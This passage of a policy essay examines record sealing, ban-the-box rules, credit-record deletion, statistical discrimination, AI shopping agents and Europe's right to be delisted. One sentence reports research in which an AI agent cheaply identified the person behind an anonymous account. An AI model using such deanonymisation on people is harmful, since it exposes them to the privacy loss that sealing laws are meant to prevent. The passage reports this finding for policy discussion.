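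Sealing made no detectable difference to employment. The published appendix gives figures for about 38,000 people outside Philadelphia, 82% of whom had some wages in 2018. Philadelphia seldom charges fines in such cases, so it had almost nobody in the comparison group. After sealing, the sealed group did better than the comparison group by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, so the true effect was probably between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of one point.

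The test has weaknesses. The pandemic began partway through the sealing, and people who can't or won't pay court fees may differ from those who do in other ways, though employment in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. There is weak evidence of a benefit for Black defendants. The statistical model predicts a gain of 2.7 points for them if the state had sealed their records immediately, but no record in the data was that recent, and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

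### The seven-year limit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, provided a second test that did not depend on fines or the pandemic. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, it bars background-check companies from reporting charges that were filed more than seven years ago and did not lead to a conviction. The court file stays public, but the charge no longer appears in the report that most employers buy.

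To check whether companies obey this rule, Agan and colleagues obtained data from one large company on background checks that covered more than 11 million charges. More than a quarter of the reported charges had ended in dismissal, but none of these was more than seven years old. Convictions, which federal law lets companies report forever, still appeared after seven years.

The researchers then looked for a jump in employment after the seventh year among about 200,000 people whose known charges had all ended without a conviction, and found none. For misdemeanor charges, the share of people with wages was 0.2 percentage points below the existing trend, with a standard error of 0.2, so a gain of even half a point is very unlikely. The estimate for felony charges was also close to zero, though less precise.

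Maryland goes further than federal law by also barring convictions more than seven years old from background-check reports for low-paid jobs. After seven years, employment there followed the same path as in states where employers could still see the convictions.

The one exception was gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. Two years before the seven-year mark, about 0.3% of the people in the study had income from a gig platform. One year after it, the share was 0.4 percentage points higher, more than double. The increase came mainly from people with convictions, and it was about as large in states that do not limit the reporting of old convictions as in states that do. The platforms may therefore be applying a seven-year rule of their own, but in both groups of states people's chances improved when the company stopped looking at the old conviction.

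### Why a clean record came too late

Gig platforms check criminal records but give little weight to work history. Agan and colleagues think this explains why sealing helped there and almost nowhere else. In their view, a new charge makes someone lose a job or keeps them from getting the next one. That leaves them with a gap in their résumé, less experience and perhaps less hope, and they drift towards temporary agencies and restaurant work, which lead to fewer good offers. By the time the state hides the record, employers have other reasons to prefer someone else. Sealing seems to have come too late even for the newest records in the Pennsylvania test, which were about 18 months old.

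Medical debt relief offers a parallel. In one American experiment, cancelling debts more than a year old did not improve people's finances or mental health. In another, cancelling debt before patients left the hospital led them to use more health care afterwards.

Two other explanations probably account for part of the result. Employers say they mind an old record much less than a new one, so sealing it after seven years can't help much. People who get records were also often struggling beforehand. *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes most of the earnings gap between workers with and without records to differences that existed before the record. The career-damage account fits the gig result better than either explanation, but both suggest that sealing could not have closed the whole gap, however early it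 came.

A California policy has produced similar results. In 2014 the state's voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some felonies, including drug possession, into misdemeanors and let people have old convictions reduced. A public defender's office got many of these reductions without its clients asking for them, so the results did not depend on who chose to apply. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found no average effect on employment. They also ran a randomised trial, in which people told about their reduction did no better than people who were not told. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago suggests in its summary of the study that policies acting earlier, on arrests, convictions or skills, may do more to reduce the economic harm.

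New Zealand's clean slate law automatically conceals the convictions of people who go seven years without another one. The economists Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum found no effect on employment at the seven-year mark. Their finding is relevant to Michigan because both laws cover convictions, while the Pennsylvania test covered only charges without a conviction. A study of Massachusetts, which limited employers' access to older records through a new state database, also found no employment benefit.

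Campaigners have been slow to recognize this. Brookings wrote in April 2026 that record-sealing laws improve employment outcomes, and Detroit Future City's case for automatic sealing cites the 23% wage gain that Prescott and Starr found. That figure describes people who sought an expungement, so it poorly predicts the outcomes of the 950,000 people whose convictions Michigan set aside automatically.

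Sealing may still have benefits that don't appear in tax records. A clean record could help someone rent a flat or volunteer at their child's school, and a person may be glad that the state no longer makes public what they did at 19. The evidence on jobs is a reason to seal records earlier rather than to stop sealing them.

### Where the automation breaks down

Michigan's state police run a program called the Rules Engine, which scans their database of criminal records every day. It checks the type of offence, the maximum penalty and the time that has passed. For felonies it also checks the prison department's database, because the waiting period may start at the end of a sentence. It then marks eligible convictions as set aside and sends the courts a daily list. A court can reinstate a conviction if the program made a mistake.

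The program recognises an offence by a legal code attached to the conviction. In January 2025, 234,515 convictions in the state database had no such code, so the program skipped them even if they were eligible. A missing code on a recent conviction also stops the program from clearing older ones, and an open case that a prosecutor never formally closed can do the same. Staff had yet to resolve mismatches between police and prison records for about 64,000 other felonies.

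Detroit runs a free service, Project Clean Slate, that helps residents with these problems. In 2024 it handled 1,364 convictions eligible for automatic sealing, of which 224 had stalled because of a missing code. The share among all eligible convictions is probably lower, since people tend to seek help when something has gone wrong. Most of the stalled convictions dated from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and many were for minor offences such as driving on a suspended licence. Old offences can therefore be the hardest to clear, although they are the least useful to an employer.

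In 2020, Prescott and Starr expected automatic expungement to cost almost nothing per record once a state had set it up. Chen and colleagues, who have interviewed officials and eligible people in nine states, found that most cases still need manual work. A Utah police official told them that computers could match only 14% or 15% of court orders to the right record, and staff had to research the rest. Pennsylvania had to build its system three times because it had three separate court systems. In Connecticut, the prison system's software was so old that officials brought programmers back from retirement.

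Unlike the other obstacles to sealing, the requirement to pay fines first was a deliberate choice by Pennsylvania's legislature. It excluded people who could not afford to pay, and they may also have needed jobs the most. The state dropped the requirement in late 2020 and sealed the remaining records in 2021, although people must still pay any compensation they owe to victims.

Chien (2025), a law professor who studies the gap between who is eligible for relief and who receives it, argues that states should also check the results through government audits and a formal process for people to complain and get errors corrected. Without these, a person whose conviction the program missed will usually learn of the mistake only when an employer finds the conviction.

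### People who were never told

Michigan notifies the court when it sets aside a conviction, but does not notify the person convicted. People who want to know whether their conviction has been set aside must either pay $10 for a search on a state website, which does not cover the most minor misdemeanors, or send fingerprints to the police with a $30 fee. Officials have some excuse, because they lack current addresses and a letter sent to the wrong house could reveal to neighbours the conviction the law was meant to hide.

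People who do not know that their record has been sealed may skip jobs that require a background check, or disclose a conviction they no longer have to mention. Like the voters who stayed home because they doubted the secrecy of the ballot, they may not use a protection they have. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* reports that many of the 105 eligible people interviewed in four states, including Pennsylvania, did not know when the state had sealed their records.

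Wahmhoff and Lageson, in *Seeking State Recognition in Automated Policymaking*, surveyed 750 eligible people in Michigan and four other states. They found that 94% thought the state should notify people, and more favoured a posted letter than an email, text or phone call. Several interviewees wanted the letter as proof. One said that a text saying "you're good" would not mean much, whereas a certified letter would. Others suggested telling people when they renewed a driving licence, which would avoid the problem of old addresses.

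Chen and colleagues suspect that poor implementation and people's lack of awareness help explain why researchers have found so little effect on employment. The California trial counts against the awareness explanation, because telling people that their convictions had been reduced did not help them find work. But a felony reduced to a misdemeanor still appears on a person's record, and people who learn that their whole record is sealed might respond more strongly. A state could test this cheaply by mailing notices to a random half of the people whose records it seals.

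### Copies the state does not control

A state can seal only its own records. Detroit's service has found a growing number of cases in which a court's public files still showed a conviction that the state police had already set aside. A background-check company that copied the court's files before the sealing may keep selling the old version until it updates its copy. Federal law requires these companies to take reasonable steps to make their reports as accurate as possible, and people have sued over reports that included expunged cases. But applicants first have to find out why they were rejected, and they may lose the job before the company corrects the mistake.

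Other copies of the records fall outside these rules. Operators of people-search sites usually say they do not sell reports for hiring, so they do not consider themselves bound by the seven-year limit. Sweden had the same problem with Lexbase.

News reports are the hardest to remove, because American publishers have a constitutional right to report true facts from court. In Connecticut, police arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges in 2010, and the state later dropped the case. Under state law she could then swear that she had never been arrested. She sued local news organisations that refused to take down their stories, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against her, because the law changed her legal status but not the fact that the arrest had happened. In Europe she could have asked Google to remove the stories from searches for her name.

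Agan and colleagues thought such copies were unlikely to explain their results, because most employers would have had to run costly searches of their own, which would be highly impractical for large firms. That was reasonable for the years they studied, which end in 2021, but searches have since become much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' agent could search the web and identify the person behind an anonymous account for only a few dollars, and searching for old arrest stories about a named applicant is easier.

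The seven-year limit applies only to background-check companies, so an employer that does its own search can use whatever it finds unless state law restricts it. Sealing is therefore most effective against employers who buy a standard report, as most still do. It will become less effective if they switch to doing their own searches. Congress could slow that by extending the seven-year limit to searches that employers run with their own software. Enforcing this would require employers to keep a log of those searches.

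### A "right to remain unfinished"

If hiding records becomes harder, the law could instead limit what people do with them. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2026) makes the most developed recent proposal of this kind. It considers how long an accurate record that the state has good reason to keep should influence decisions about someone who may have changed.

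They take their answer from two philosophers. G. W. F. Hegel described a hard-hearted judge who hears a wrongdoer confess and still treats the deed as the whole truth about the person. Hannah Arendt wrote that nobody can undo an action, and that without forgiveness we would be "confined to one single deed" for the rest of our lives. Fenwick and colleagues argue that digital records can combine these dangers. The record fixes what others think of a person, and software that uses it to predict behaviour then affects decisions about bail, parole or work. In response they propose a "right to remain unfinished", meaning that no record, profile or model should have the last word on who someone is or could become. Four narrower rights would put it into practice:

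- **Less weight for older records.** A conviction would normally count for less as time passed, and an institution that still relied on it would have to explain why. The rate could vary, so an offence against a child might stay relevant to childcare work for much longer than to a warehouse job.
- **Re-evaluation.** A person could ask for a new assessment without disputing the facts, and offer evidence such as steady work, treatment or years without an offence. The institution would have to reconsider but could reach the same conclusion.
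- **Reassessment of inferences.** A label such as "high risk" would expire after a set period unless someone assessed the person again. An old score could not simply feed into a new one.
- **Time limits on use.** After a certain time, some types of decision could no longer take the record into account, even though the state kept it in an archive.

The last of these is a use limit, and the seven-year rule shows that a version of it can work. Companies holding millions of old charges leave them out of reports because the law requires it. Fenwick and colleagues also make a good case that software doesn't make forgiveness impossible. Engineers can build a system in which a classification expires unless someone deliberately renews it, whereas a human judge can't be made to forget what she knows.

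That reply works less well outside courts and prisons. A manager who has found an old conviction online is in the same position as the human judge, and can give other reasons for choosing someone else. Software might also reach the same result indirectly, for instance by marking down an applicant for the gap in employment that the conviction caused. Fenwick and colleagues write mainly about criminal justice and say little about how to enforce these rights against a private employer. The rights would be most useful where an institution has to give written reasons that someone else can review, as parole boards and licensing authorities often do.

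They also leave open how quickly a record should count for less, which data could help settle. Agan and colleagues found that people in Bexar County were no more likely to have a new criminal case six years after their last conviction or charge than a random member of the population. Their records covered only that county, so they would have missed offences by people who moved away. Even so, a legislature could reasonably treat seven years as long enough for most offences.

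### Public safety and the right to know

Opponents of sealing say employers, landlords and neighbours need to know who has committed crimes so they can protect themselves. Prescott and Starr answer that people do not run checks on everyone they meet, and that an employer who turns someone away only moves the risk elsewhere. Turning people away may even increase the risk, since people without work or a home are more likely to reoffend. Police and courts can still see sealed records.

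This answer is strong for ordinary jobs but weaker for those that give someone unusual access to potential victims. A care home that rejects a man convicted of stealing from patients reduces the overall risk of theft, because few other jobs would give him the same opportunity. Legislatures have mostly dealt with this by excluding serious offences and letting some employers see more of a person's record. Prescott and Starr's low reoffending figures also come from people with one conviction who had stayed out of trouble for five years and satisfied a judge. Prescott and Starr expect somewhat higher rates if states seal records for a wider group, though perhaps still lower than if those records had stayed open.

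If a record does most of its damage to a career within the first 18 months, states would need to seal it almost at once to prevent that damage. But that is also when a record best predicts another offence. Agan and colleagues found that a recent record, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another criminal case within five years. A state that waits until the risk has passed will usually be too late to prevent most of the damage.

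Early sealing is still the better choice for charges that did not end in conviction. The state has not proved that the person did anything, and it should not let employers punish them because of an accusation. Pennsylvania already seals such charges without a waiting period, and Agan and colleagues would like someone to study the results. The choice is less clear for convictions. One compromise would be to let a court seal a first minor conviction early when a job offer depends on it, and to leave the rest to be sealed automatically later.

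Another objection is that the public has a right to know what its courts have done. Fenwick and colleagues partly agree, saying that exposing wrongdoing can be necessary, especially when powerful people have escaped punishment, and that nobody should use forgiveness as a reason to silence victims. Their proposals would leave the record in the archive. Prescott and Starr point out that few people want everything about everyone to be public, and that American law keeps tax, health and school records private even though employers would find them useful. Norway makes some tax information public, but the general point holds.

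Open records also let the public check whether courts treat people fairly, which it couldn't do if a state sealed them from everyone. Michigan avoided this problem by giving Prescott and Starr its expunged cases with the names removed. They could count arrests and compare wages without learning who anyone was, and their findings are now part of the public debate over whether the state should seal more records.

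## What employers and lenders do when a bad record is hidden

Employers still care about convictions after a state seals them. When they can no longer see which applicants have a record, they may start to guess from the rest of the application, and will then reject some people who have no record. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of their group because information about the person is missing. Lenders can do the same when the law deletes old defaults. If guessing is common, laws that hide records shift part of the harm of a bad record onto people who did nothing wrong, often in the groups the laws were meant to help.

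### The price of a loan

Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. Eighty of them have always paid their debts and have a 5% risk of default. The other 20 have defaulted before and have a 20% risk. The lender recovers nothing from a default and only needs to break even.

If the lender can see who has defaulted before, it charges the two groups different rates. Among the safer borrowers, 95 in every 100 repay, and they have to cover the loss on the other five, which takes an interest rate of about 5.3%. Among the riskier ones only 80 in every 100 repay, so the rate is 25%. (For a default risk of *p*, the break-even rate is *p*/(1 − *p*).)

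Now suppose a law requires the records of the old defaults to be deleted. The lender expects eight of the 100 borrowers to default, four from each group, but can't tell the groups apart, so it charges everyone 8.7%. Each safer borrower pays about $34 more for the loan, and each riskier one pays about $163 less.

Some people would accept that as a kind of insurance, since anyone can lose a job or fall ill. But the safer borrowers don't have to borrow. If half of them decide 8.7% is too much, the lender has 60 customers left and expects six of them to default. It must then charge 11.1%, which may drive away more of the safer borrowers. Hiding the defaults can therefore reduce lending as well as redistribute it.

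### Ban the box

The best-known rules of this kind in hiring are called "ban the box", after the box that applicants tick on a form if they have a conviction. The rules only delay the question until after a first screening or a conditional offer, and the employer may then run a background check. Supporters hope that a manager who has met a good applicant will care less about an old conviction. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the rule, though many of these rules cover only government jobs.

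New Jersey and New York City extended the rule to private employers in 2015. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent employers there about 15,000 online applications from invented young men, before and after the change. Most were for entry-level jobs at shop and restaurant chains. The applications went out in pairs, one with a name that suggested a Black man and the other a white man. Agan and Starr decided at random which applicants had a felony conviction, a year's gap in their work history, or a GED instead of a high school diploma.

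Employers who asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without, according to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The question was therefore a real barrier, but removing it widened the gap between white and Black applicants. Before companies dropped the question because of new ban-the-box rules, they called back 11.5% of white applicants and 10.7% of Black applicants, a difference small enough to be chance. Afterwards, they called back 14.8% and 10.4%.

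White applicants with convictions gained most from the change. Black applicants with convictions gained much less, and Black applicants without convictions lost callbacks. Employers seem to have assumed that white applicants had clean records and that many Black applicants did not.

Employers guessed badly about who had a criminal record. According to J-PAL, having a GED predicts a record much better than race does, yet employers treated applicants with a GED the same as those with a high school diploma. They also overestimated the difference in conviction rates between Black and white men.

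The experiment measured callbacks rather than hiring, and only 37% of the stores had previously asked about convictions. Half of the invented applicants had convictions, probably a far higher share than among real applicants. *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a reply from the workers' rights organisation NELP, disputed the claim that the policy harms young Black men and pointed to guidance that already bars employers from rejecting everyone with a record. Employers who discriminate deserve blame, but a legislature still has to plan for how they will behave, and laws against racial discrimination in hiring are notoriously hard to enforce.

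### The dispute over employment

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, examined whether real people lost work. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey, from 2004 to 2014, and compared changes in employment in places that adopted a rule with those in places that had not yet adopted one. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently.

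After a rule took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of about 5%. Hispanic men were an estimated 2.3 points less likely to have one, but the evidence for this was weaker. Employment rose among some people whom employers would rarely suspect of a recent conviction, including older Black men without degrees. The harm to Black men was greater when unemployment was high and smaller where they made up more of the population. Both patterns fit the idea that employers were guessing who had a record, since an employer can avoid a whole group only if it has enough other applicants.

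Later work has weakened this result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected miscoded laws in Doleac and Hansen's data and repeated the analysis. The results from the Current Population Survey changed little, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a clear effect. Burton and Wasser could not explain the disagreement by differences in who took part or in how the surveys weight their answers. A larger survey should be better at detecting an effect of this size, so the lack of a clear effect there counts against the original finding.

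Kaestner and Wang extended the monthly survey data to 2019, by which time many more rules covered private employers. Among young Black men without degrees, they found that the rules were associated with a fall in employment of three to four percentage points up to 2014, close to Doleac and Hansen's figure, and then a rise of about two points. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall was associated mostly with laws that applied only to state government jobs. Because those laws affect a small share of jobs, they suspect that the link is a coincidence.

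The callback experiment has held up better because Agan and Starr controlled everything about the applicants. It shows that some employers use race to guess at a record they can't see. It is unresolved whether Black men missed out on many jobs nationwide as a result, and the newer evidence points to a small effect or none.

In November 2013 Seattle barred public and private employers from asking about criminal records until after a first screening. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs*, found no meaningful gain for people with records in any of three comparisons. He linked wage records to court and arrest records for about 300,000 people in Washington State, whose earnings three years after a first conviction were about 30% lower than three years before it. He compared people who left prison for the Seattle area with people who went elsewhere in the state, and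 people on probation in Seattle with those in other cities. He also compared total employment among people with records in Seattle's county and in nearby counties. In the prison sample he could have detected an employment effect of less than one percentage point.

Rose offers two explanations. Employers could still run a check later and reject the applicant, as most large retailers do. People with convictions may also apply mainly to firms that don't mind a record, and he found that after a first conviction people moved out of retail and health care and into restaurant work and waste services. If so, the rules could do little for people with records, who rarely apply to strict employers, while harming Black men without records, whom those employers would wrongly suspect.

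Other studies had different results. Two found gains, one in high-crime neighbourhoods and one in public-sector jobs for people with records, while a study of Massachusetts found a slight fall in earnings. If the effect were large, the results would probably all be in the same direction.

### Bad debts that expire

Lenders have worked with disappearing records for decades. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law that also limits background-check companies, makes credit bureaus drop a bankruptcy from their reports after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. More than 90% of countries with credit bureaus had some rule like this in 2007. These American limits don't apply to lenders' own records, so a bank that lost money on a customer's bankruptcy 12 years ago can apparently still hold it against them.

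Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, used credit reports to study what happens when a past bankruptcy is removed from them. From 1994 to 1997, one dataset followed 44,000 people who had a past bankruptcy. The law fixes the removal date, so removal doesn't mean that anything in the person's life has changed. Musto compared each person's report before and after removal, and used people whose bankruptcies stayed on their reports to account for changes that would have happened over the year anyway.

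People who already had fairly good scores gained most. Their scores jumped past those of about 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800 on average. In the longer term, people whose mark was removed owed more and fell behind on payments more often than their original scores predicted. Musto concludes that removal made them riskier customers, but his data cover only a couple of years and cannot show what the extra credit was worth to them.

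Musto studied the people whose records disappeared. To find out who else is affected, researchers needed a deletion large enough to change how lenders treated everyone.

### Chile's deletion of 2012

In February 2012, Chile's Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos in total (about $5,000), partly to help people who had fallen into debt after the 2010 earthquake. This cleared the records of 21% of Chilean adults. Lenders could no longer distinguish them from people who had never defaulted, except that banks could still see defaults on loans from other banks through their regulator. The defaults hidden from banks were mainly unpaid bills at department stores, which issue far more credit cards in Chile than banks do.

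*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) used a machine-learning model to predict each bank customer's risk of default with and without the deleted records. Removing the records raised the predicted risk for 61% of people, mostly customers with no defaults who otherwise resembled people who had defaulted. Those whose predicted risk rose most were poorer and borrowed less than average.

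The researchers then compared these groups with customers whose predicted risk hardly changed. Before the deletion, borrowing in all the groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, it rose by about 12% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months, because more people now looked riskier than safer. The typical interest rate on small loans also rose, from 26% to about 31%, while rates on large loans did not change.

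Deletion raised defaulters' borrowing by 46% relative to that of people who had never defaulted, but part of the difference arose because the second group was borrowing less. Liberman and colleagues would have missed these losses if they had only compared the two groups.

Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that such policies often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help." The study supports him on lending, but it did not count benefits outside the credit market, such as relief for someone whom an earthquake had pushed into default. Liberman and colleagues describe their results as the cost of providing such benefits.

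In 2017 American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from people's reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from groups in which such records had been common, as in Chile.

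### Credit records and jobs

Employers in some countries look at credit reports too. In Sweden a default stays on a person's credit report for about three years, and a rule change altered the exact length. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) used this change, together with Swedish tax and employment data, to measure the effect on work. According to an abstract by Bos and Liberman, people whose defaults disappeared sooner were more likely to have a job, less likely to be self-employed, and had higher incomes. The version published in 2018 found that one more year with a default on record lowered employment by about three percentage points and yearly earnings by about $1,000. The study did not measure whether other applicants lost the jobs these people got.

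American evidence suggests the opposite. *Bad Credit, No Problem* used tax records to compare people whose bankruptcies had been removed from their credit reports with people whose bankruptcies were still listed. Removal led to a large increase in credit but had no effect on jobs or pay. A hidden bankruptcy still strongly predicted whether someone would fall behind on debts, but it did not predict how they would do at work. The two countries' results may differ because American credit reports show a bankruptcy for seven or ten years, depending on its type, whereas a Swedish default disappears after about three.

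This suggests a way to decide which facts to hide. Hiding a fact that is irrelevant to a decision but influences it anyway helps the person concerned without making anyone else look riskier than they are. But if the fact predicts what the decision-maker cares about, as an unpaid debt does for a lender, hiding it will make other people look riskier than they are.

### When forgetting improves incentives

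The economists Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi argue that deleting a default from a borrower's record can make borrowers more careful, though it can also make them careless. In their model, some borrowers always repay, while others repay more often if they make an effort. A default shows that a borrower belongs to the second group. Lenders then charge that borrower a high rate regardless of later behavior, so the borrower has no good reputation to protect and little reason to make an effort.

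If the law requires that a past default be hidden from lenders, the borrower again has a reason to avoid defaulting. In the lending example, someone with a past default would pay 8.7% instead of 25%, and a new default would put them back at 25%. The drawback is that people who have not yet defaulted have less reason to avoid it, because they know a default will eventually be hidden.

Elul and Gottardi show that forgetting some defaults is best overall if borrowers care enough about the future and loans to careless borrowers do not lose too much money. They also argue that the law must require this, because no lender would choose to ignore a default it knew about.

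The evidence for the hopeful half of the argument is mixed. Musto's former bankrupts became less reliable after the mark disappeared. In Chile, the number of people with reported defaults was almost back to its old level three years after the deletion. But neither result is a clean test. Musto could not see how the same people would have behaved if the mark had stayed. Chile's deletion was an unexpected benefit to people who had already defaulted, although Congress had passed a similar law in 2002 and some borrowers may have hoped for another. Bos and Liberman add that the risk of losing job prospects gives people another reason to repay, which may support lending without collateral, but that losing those prospects also makes a bad year worse for vulnerable households.

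### When software can infer the hidden fact

Most of these studies concern human managers or fairly simple credit scores. Better software changes the effects of hiding a record, because it can often infer the hidden fact from other data.

In the lending example, suppose a model uses applicants' bank account activity to flag 25 of the 100 as likely past defaulters, 15 of whom really have defaulted before. The flagged group has an average default risk of 14%, so the lender charges them 16.3%. The other 75 have an average risk of 6% and pay 6.4%. Most of the safer borrowers now pay almost as little as they did when the lender could see the records. But the ten flagged by mistake pay three times their fair price, and the five past defaulters the model missed pay about a quarter of theirs.

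A more accurate model hurts fewer innocent people, but it does so by undoing the law's protection for people with hidden records. If the model flagged exactly the right 20, the rates would return to 5.3% and 25%, and the deletion law would have no effect. When a legislature hides a record but allows unlimited inference, the law protects people only to the extent that the inference is poor.

Hiring software could make different mistakes from human managers. The managers in Agan and Starr's experiment relied on race and ignored the GED. A model trained on real data would probably reject people for having a GED instead, because that is the better clue to a conviction. Race would matter less, but the model would wrongly reject people who have a GED and no conviction. It might also use race indirectly. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel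 Schwarcz, who argue that removing a protected characteristic from a model's data does not help much, because a sophisticated model will use anything that partly stands in for it, such as location or spending. The paper also cites a study in which automated lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than similar white borrowers.

### Letting an AI agent do the shopping

Mukherjee and Chang hope that AI might also remove clues about people. An AI agent could shop on a person's behalf, using its own account and a single-use card, and have the goods sent to a locker. The shop would see an ordinary order and not know who was behind it. The office-supplies retailer Staples once varied its online prices by customers' estimated locations, which it could not have done for a customer whose location it could not guess. Mukherjee and Chang argue that using agents would work better than deleting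 one fact, because agents would also withhold all the other facts from which a model could infer it.

The same anonymity would make discrimination harder to prove. The two main ways to prove it under American law are to show that a seller treated a customer worse than a similar customer from another group, or that a neutral-looking practice harmed one group more than others. Both require somebody to know which customers belonged to which group, and a shop that deals only with agents has no such records. Since 2009, courts have also expected a plaintiff to state specific facts that make her claim plausible before she can demand the other side's documents. Mukherjee and Chang describe a loop in which she needs those documents to state the facts that would let her demand them.

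A shop that really cannot tell customers apart cannot discriminate between them, but an agent may hide its user imperfectly. A delivery address, the device or payment details could reveal enough for a pricing model to sort customers, but too little for a court to establish what happened. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge the leaks but say less about this combination, which seems the most likely one in practice.

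They may also overstate how hard proof would be. Agan and Starr detected racial discrimination without personnel files by inventing the applicants themselves. Researchers or regulators could likewise send a shop pairs of agents that differ in one clue, such as the delivery area, and compare the prices. To deal with fraud, Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies providing agents keep records and release them only on a judge's order. A customer could also use such records to show who she was and what she paid.

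Wealthy and technically skilled people would probably get good agents first, and shops would go on profiling everybody else. Mukherjee and Chang want governments to subsidise agents or make large platforms offer them free. Shops could also refuse to serve agents, which current law generally allows. Shops that accepted agents might still draw conclusions about customers from their use of one. If mainly people with something to hide used agents, shops would charge all agents more, and customers with nothing to hide would have a reason to give their names.

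Agents also don't help when the other side has to know who it is dealing with. A lender needs to find the borrower again, and an employer will meet the person it hires. For loans and jobs, the choice is still between hiding particular facts and limiting how people use them.

### Hiding a fact or forbidding its use

In the loan example, a lender that obeys a use limit must ignore past defaults, so it charges everyone 8.7%, the same rate as a lender that cannot see them.

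In hiring, use limits are usually narrower: they stop an employer from rejecting someone over an irrelevant conviction, but still let it see that other applicants have none. An employer who knows that a Black applicant has a clean record has no reason to guess whether they have a conviction. Doleac and Hansen cite research by the economist Abigail Wozniak that fits this reasoning. When employers began to require drug tests, Black employment rose by between 7% and 30%, because people who did not use drugs could now prove it. Many people had expected Black workers to lose out.

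The University of Texas Medical Branch, a public hospital and medical school, tried both methods at once. In September 2014 it removed the question about convictions from its application form and told interviewers not to ask. It also limited the reasons for withdrawing an offer after the background check. Officials had to assess each case by how old the offence was and whether it mattered for the job. A theft conviction counted heavily against someone who would handle money.

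*Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 applications that reached the background check between 2012 and 2018. After the policy took effect, people with convictions were no more likely to get a conditional offer, or to keep it once the check came back. The researchers think hiring managers may have begun to rely more on traits associated with a record. The study covered one employer with fairly educated applicants, and the policy applied to all its staff at once, so there was no comparison group. Still, the results suggest that a careful written limit on the use of records does not by itself change whom managers choose.

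The methods differ most in how easily a breach can be detected. A rule that tells a company to withhold information is easy to check, because an inspector can read what the company supplies. Agan and colleagues could confirm from a background-check company's reports that it obeyed the seven-year limit. Inspectors can also see whether an application form asks about criminal records. In Minneapolis and St Paul, 21% of businesses still asked in 2016, in breach of the rule, according to a survey that Kaestner and Wang cite. A manager who quietly searches for an applicant's name, or guesses whether the applicant has a record, leaves no such evidence.

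An employer can break a limit on the use of records without anyone outside seeing it, so enforcement depends on making the employer explain its decision. Seattle's law requires an employer to tell an applicant that it is rejecting them because of a record, hold the job open for two days and have a legitimate business reason. That gives the applicant something to dispute. By the end of 2015 the city had opened inquiries into 184 employers, and most of its investigations ended in a settlement. Employers who gave another reason for the rejection probably escaped notice.

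No single applicant in Agan and Starr's experiment could have known that race had influenced the decision, because the pattern showed only across thousands of applications. This kind of test is much easier when software scores the applications, since an inspector with access to the hiring model can submit the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the scores.

This would not catch a model that infers an expired default from a person's spending. To find out whether its decisions correlate with the hidden defaults, an inspector would need to know who had defaulted. A regulator could keep the expired records only to test lenders' decisions against them, much as Michigan let researchers study its expunged convictions with names removed.

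## Google and the right to be delisted in Europe

A law can hide an old default from most lenders by making credit bureaus drop it, because lenders buy most of their reports from a few bureaus. Search engines hold a similar position on the web. Someone curious about a stranger usually searches for the name on Google and will seldom find a page that Google leaves out. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to delist a page, which removes it from the results of searches for their name but leaves it online.

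### A debt from 1998

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* announced the forced sale of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a lawyer, over social security debts. It later put its old pages online. In 2009 Costeja asked the newspaper to remove the notices because he had resolved the matter years before. It refused because it had been legally justified in publishing them, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a summary by the Estonian human-rights guide Inimõigustegiid.

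Costeja then complained to Spain's data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google, whose search results for his name linked to the notices. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper but told Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required.

The judges ruled for Costeja in May 2014. They held that a search engine is responsible for its own handling of personal data, so it may have to remove a link even when the page behind it is lawful. They reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The US Supreme Court had made much the same argument about the FBI's criminal records in 1989. Under the European ruling, people can ask a search engine to remove links that are "inadequate,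 irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", and they do not have to prove that the links harmed them. The right does not apply when the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because the person holds public office.

Costeja became famous for the debt he wanted people to forget. In 2015 the Spanish authority refused his request to delist commentary on the case, which by then was of public interest.

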